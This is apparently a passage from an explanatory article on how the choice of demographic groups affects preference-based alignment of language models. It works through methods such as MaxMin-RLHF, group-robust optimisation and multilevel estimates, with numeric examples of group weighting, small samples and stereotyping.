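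They collected ratings from 544 people on different ways of responding to a set of prompts. When a new prompt arrives, the system looks up earlier ones and shows the model how the group rated the possible replies. An ordinary system would simply pick the most similar prompts. Spica also uses two measures of how informative an example is for a particular group. Stability is high when members agree with one another, and contrast is high when individual members rate some replies much higher than others. Each is based on a variance:

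stability = −(variance between members' ratings of the same reply)

contrast = variance between one member's ratings of different replies

Both are averaged over all the replies and members. Suppose that three groups rate a religious and a secular reply to the grieving user from 1 to 5:

| Ratings (religious reply, secular reply) | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 5 and 1 | 0 | 4 |
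| Half give 5 and 1, half give 1 and 5 | −4 | 4 |
| Everyone gives 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first group has a clear common preference, so its ratings make a good example. The second and third groups both have average ratings of 3 and 3, but members of the second feel strongly and disagree with each other, while members of the third don't mind either way. A system that stored only averages would treat these two groups as identical. Stability is the negative of within-group variance, so a partition that leaves a lot of disagreement inside its groups will supply few stable examples.

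In the final test, 120 people rated the resulting replies. Spica raised ratings by 0.05 points on a five-point scale overall, and by up to 0.16 points for a single group, compared with picking examples by similarity alone. All four groups benefited from the examples when Spica picked them, while only some did when similarity alone was used. Chen and colleagues also found that a method that ignored groups was generally good enough when the aim was one set of values for everyone.

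The gains are small, since 0.16 points is 4% of the distance from 1 to 5. The sample was also small, with 120 raters, or about 30 per group if they were evenly divided. The comparison used only one way of grouping people. It shows that a group's own ratings can improve on similarity between prompts, but finding out whether party and religious attendance divide people better than age or region would require repeating the experiment with those groups.

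## How the choice of groups changes a trained model

Spica leaves the model unchanged and shows it a group's ratings with each prompt. A developer can also build groups into the training itself. Let s_g be group g's average satisfaction with a model's answers, w_g its share of the population, and K the number of groups. Training could then look for the model with the highest value of one of these:

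average over everyone = Σ w_g s_g

equal weight per group = (1/K) Σ s_g

worst-served group = the smallest s_g

The first is the average over all people, so it gives the same result however the developer groups them. The other two depend on the grouping.

### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the third goal to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the classic method described in the first section. They fit a reward model for each group, find the group with the lowest average score, adjust the chatbot in that group's favor, and repeat. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

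They first tested what happens with a single reward model for everyone. GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different tastes, in varying proportions. The last column weights the groups by size:

| Majority to minority | Majority's choices predicted | Minority's choices predicted | Everyone's choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
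| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model was less accurate than chance for the minority, but its overall accuracy was the same as with equal groups.

GPT-4 then compared the trained chatbots' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. With the single reward model at a ratio of 10 to 1, the trained chatbot won 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 45% judged by the minority's. With MaxMin training, it won 57.5% and 60%, respectively. Each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the size of the minority's gain is uncertain. In a smaller test, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. Writing one reply that suits both a grieving believer and someone who wants religion left out is harder.

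In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) pursue a similar goal without separate reward models. They calculate a loss for each group, which is high when the model ranks replies differently from the group, and train the model to make the largest group loss as small as possible. After each comparison, they raise the weight of the group it came from by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescale all the weights to add up to one.

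The researchers tested this approach on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. If the researchers number the countries in the order they list them, the two worst served at the start were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than average. Giving each country equal weight would then have reduced the influence of each comparison from Egypt and Japan.

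But the training data represented each country by its most popular answer, paired with a randomly chosen alternative. On a yes/no question, a country split 51 to 49 would look the same as a unanimous one.

Disagreement within a group also creates a problem for the worst-group objective. If a group splits evenly on every comparison, its loss can't fall below 0.69, however good the model is. A group in which 90% agree could reach 0.33, but the objective doesn't reward lowering that group's loss below 0.69, which is no better than guessing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) makes the more general criticism that a group can be far from the best result available to it even when it isn't the worst off.

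Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, therefore keep some weight on every group:

weight of group g ∝ exp((1 − h_g) / 0.1)

h_g is a running average of the group's past scores, which range from 0 to 1. Two groups with averages of 0.8 and 0.6 get weights of 12% and 88%. In tests with three small models, this weighting raised the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging, and in most set-ups the average score was higher than with pure worst-group training. However, the targets were another model's predictions of each group's opinions, so these scores don't measure agreement with actual survey answers.

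### The same people grouped in two ways

The earlier variance example shows how much the choice of groups can matter. Country A has 50 secular and 10 religious people, and country B has 10 secular and 50 religious people. Suppose a developer must choose one of two answers for everyone. Answer P pleases every secular person and no religious person. Answer Q pleases 10% of each of the four subgroups.

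| People pleased | Country A | Country B | Secular | Religious | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P | 50 of 60 (83%) | 10 of 60 (17%) | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 60 (0%) | 60 of 120 |
| Answer Q | 6 of 60 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 12 of 120 |

If the developer groups people by country, P does better, because its worst group is at 17% and Q's is at 10%. If the developer groups them by religion, P's worst group is at 0%, so Q does better, even though it pleases 48 fewer people than P.

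A less extreme rule avoids this reversal. Srewa and colleagues describe a family of rules that runs from the average to the worst group:

score = (1/α) log((1/K) Σ exp(α s_g))

When α is close to 0, the score is the plain average of the groups' figures, and when α is a large negative number, it approaches the lowest group's figure. At α = −1, P scores 0.45 by country and 0.38 by religion, while Q scores 0.10 under both groupings. Q overtakes P only if the developer groups by religion and sets α below about −7.

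The developer could also compare each group's result with the best that group could get. When people are grouped by religion, P leaves religious people 10 percentage points below their best option, while Q leaves secular people 90 points below theirs, so P would win under both partitions. But Brodkey and colleagues use a ratio called distortion, which divides a group's best attainable satisfaction by its actual satisfaction. By that measure, Q's worst result is 10, for secular people, and P's is infinite, for religious people, so Q again wins when people are grouped by religion.

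The choice of groups can matter less when the candidate answers are more varied. Suppose there were also an answer R that pleased every religious person and no secular one. A model that gave P half the time and R half the time would satisfy 50% of every group, whether the developer grouped people by country or by religion.

### How to steer the result by drawing groups

Someone who wants the model to answer P can argue for grouping by country, and someone who wants it to answer Q can argue for grouping by religion, without either mentioning the answer they want. A developer who tries several groupings and reports only one can also favor an answer this way, perhaps unintentionally.

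Equal weight per group favors members of small groups, as the earlier comparison of Portugal and India showed for countries. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if nobody's opinion changes. For example, if the groups are Christians, Muslims and non-religious people, Christians have a third of the weight. If the developer splits Christians into Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians, Christians together have three-fifths.

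Under the worst-group rule, dividing people into smaller groups can lower the worst group's average but never raise it, because a group's average always lies between the averages of its parts. Splitting a group into identical parts has no effect, but anyone who wants to reject an answer can keep dividing people until some group dislikes it.

### Crossed groups

Dividing people this way may also uncover a real problem. P pleases 83% of people in country A, but that figure hides ten religious people who get nothing. Grouping people by both country and religion puts those ten in a group of their own.

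Groups defined by several attributes at once quickly become small. Crossing the European Social Survey's thirty countries with nine categories of religion, six age bands and two genders would produce 3,240 groups. The 50,116 respondents in the European comparison would average about 15 per group, and many groups would be empty. Small groups can also look worse off by chance. If 40 groups of 25 people were all truly 50% satisfied, the lowest would typically appear to be about 28% satisfied. A method that trains for the worst-served group would then mostly be correcting for sampling error.

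Ten yes/no traits can produce up to 1,024 combinations, and Brodkey and colleagues avoid training a separate model for each one. Their method keeps one set of probabilities for the possible replies for each group. A user in several groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' probabilities, and each choice she makes updates all of her groups. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but estimating the probabilities for a group that makes up 1% of users as precisely as those for the whole population takes about a hundred times as many users overall.

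One study tested a method that accounts for groups, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. It used six overlapping groups: one included everyone, and the others were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, meaning it got about 93% of the satisfaction that its best fixed choice would have given. With a method that ignored groups, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.28, or 78% of that satisfaction, which was worse than the 1.12 from serving the coffees at random.

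The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so the groups may have been unusually informative. The mathematical guarantee covers only groups on the list. It is strongest when a group's members share a favorite reply. Groups unrelated to preferences don't improve on the worst case for a single answer.

### Borrowing strength across small groups

A multilevel model makes small groups more usable by combining their own answers with everyone else's. It extends the model behind the intraclass correlation, with group variance σ_u² and individual variance σ_e². For a group of n people with average m_g, where the overall average is m:

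estimate = m + B (m_g − m)

B = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_e²/n)

Suppose that 50% of everyone and 80% of one group want a religious reply, and that 4% of the variation lies between groups (σ_u² = 0.01 and σ_e² = 0.24). The estimate depends on the group's size:

| People in the group | Weight on the group's own answers (B) | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 59% |
| 100 | 81% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 79% |

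When groups are crossed, the model can start from what country and religion each predict instead of from the overall average. Suppose the average is 50%, people in a country are 10 points above it, and members of a religion are 20 points below it. The starting point for members of that religion in that country is then 40%. If eight of ten respondents from this group want the religious reply, and such groups usually differ from the prediction by only 5 points, the estimate is 44%. This keeps the developer from overreacting to ten people. But if 80% of the group really do want the religious reply, the estimate hides the kind of difference that crossing the groups was meant to reveal.

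Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to the chatbot safety ratings discussed earlier. They found strong combined effects of race and gender among South Asian and East Asian women, and an effect of education specific to Indigenous raters. The education result needs a larger sample because only ten raters were Indigenous. Each rater judged about 400 conversations on average, which helps measure those ten people's views more precisely but gives little evidence of how far other Indigenous people would agree.

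The same idea can be part of training. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF weakens when the worst-served group is small, because its reward model has too little data. They instead learn a set of traits from everyone's choices and describe each group as a mixture of them. A small group's data then has to determine only the mixture. They tested this with artificial groups that partly agreed. In the film-review task, both groups liked brevity but the minority also wanted positive reviews. In the math task, both wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred short ones and the minority step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score:

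| Minority's share | Film reviews: separate / shared | Math: separate / shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 / 0.687 | 0.239 / 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 / 0.690 | 0.137 / 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 / 0.706 | 0.194 / 0.293 |
| 15% | – | 0.317 / 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 / 0.725 | 0.296 / 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.415 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. On the math task, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%, which would make sense if the group then had enough data of its own and the shared traits fitted it imperfectly. But the separate models scored lower at 5% than at 1%, which suggests that results varied considerably between training runs, so the exact minority size at which separate models become better is uncertain.

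### Groups or individuals as the parties

One argument for representing groups is that the egalitarian rule often can't choose between answers when applied to individuals. Both P and Q leave somebody with nothing, so the worst-off person does equally badly. Group averages also even out careless choices, and a developer can estimate the averages without knowing much about any one person.

If a model is trained to give the answer most users prefer, the same people may lose every time. For example, if secular users slightly outnumber religious ones, religious users could fail to get their preferred answer on every prompt where the two groups disagree. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers a developer who can collect only a limited amount of feedback. Maximizing average benefit can leave some groups below an acceptable minimum, even when the developer could collect enough feedback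 to meet every group's minimum. Giving groups suitable weights can correct this.

The main objection to treating groups equally is that each member of a smaller group then has more influence than each member of a larger one. A group's average also doesn't describe every member's experience. The ten religious people in country A, for example, gain nothing from living in the country that P serves best. People who fit none of the listed groups aren't represented, and people who fit several may be counted more than once.

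Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, group people by their favorite answer, so nobody needs a demographic label. They want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best. The simplest such rule picks a person at random and uses their favorite, but pairwise choices alone don't always reveal how many people have each favorite, so their method works out which shares are consistent with the data.

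Under an exactly proportional rule, the grieving user in the first example would get the religious reply 40% of the time, instead of less than 2%. But if the model doesn't know who is asking, only 52% of users would get the reply they prefer, compared with 60% if everyone got the secular one.

Kim and colleagues also limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. In the strictest version, a group with 10% of the population can't raise the probability of its favorite answer above 10%. The worst-group rule has no such limit, so a group could gain more weight by claiming to dislike everything except its favorite answer.

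Using groups to check a model is easier to defend than treating them as the parties it should represent. A check can divide people in many overlapping ways at once, and nobody has to decide how much weight each group gets.

### When the model guesses the group

Brodkey and colleagues assume that the model knows each user's groups. If it has to infer them, it can easily be wrong. Suppose 2% of users belong to a religious minority, and half of its members mention fasting, compared with 2% of other users. Among 10,000 users, 100 members and 196 other people mention it, so only about a third of the people who mention it are members. If 70% of members and 30% of others want a religious reply, about 44% of the people who mention fasting want one. A model that treats mentioning fasting as proof of membership will therefore give most of these people a religious reply they don't want.

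Training can also turn an accurate finding into a stereotype. The amplification of majorities described in the first section also happens within a group. If 60% of Catholics prefer a religious reply, a model trained on their choices could give it to 98% of the users it assumes are Catholic, even though the data contains no false statement about Catholics.

To detect stereotyping, Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups barely differ. If a model's answers to those questions change with the group label, the model is making up a difference. They also recommend rewording the label to check that the result doesn't depend on its phrasing. With images and audio, a model may also infer someone's culture from a superficial cue. Developers can test for this with pairs of scenarios that differ only in that cue.

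Often the model doesn't need to guess which group a user belongs to. Someone who asks how to exercise while fasting needs advice about water, food and timing, and the model can give it without guessing their religion.
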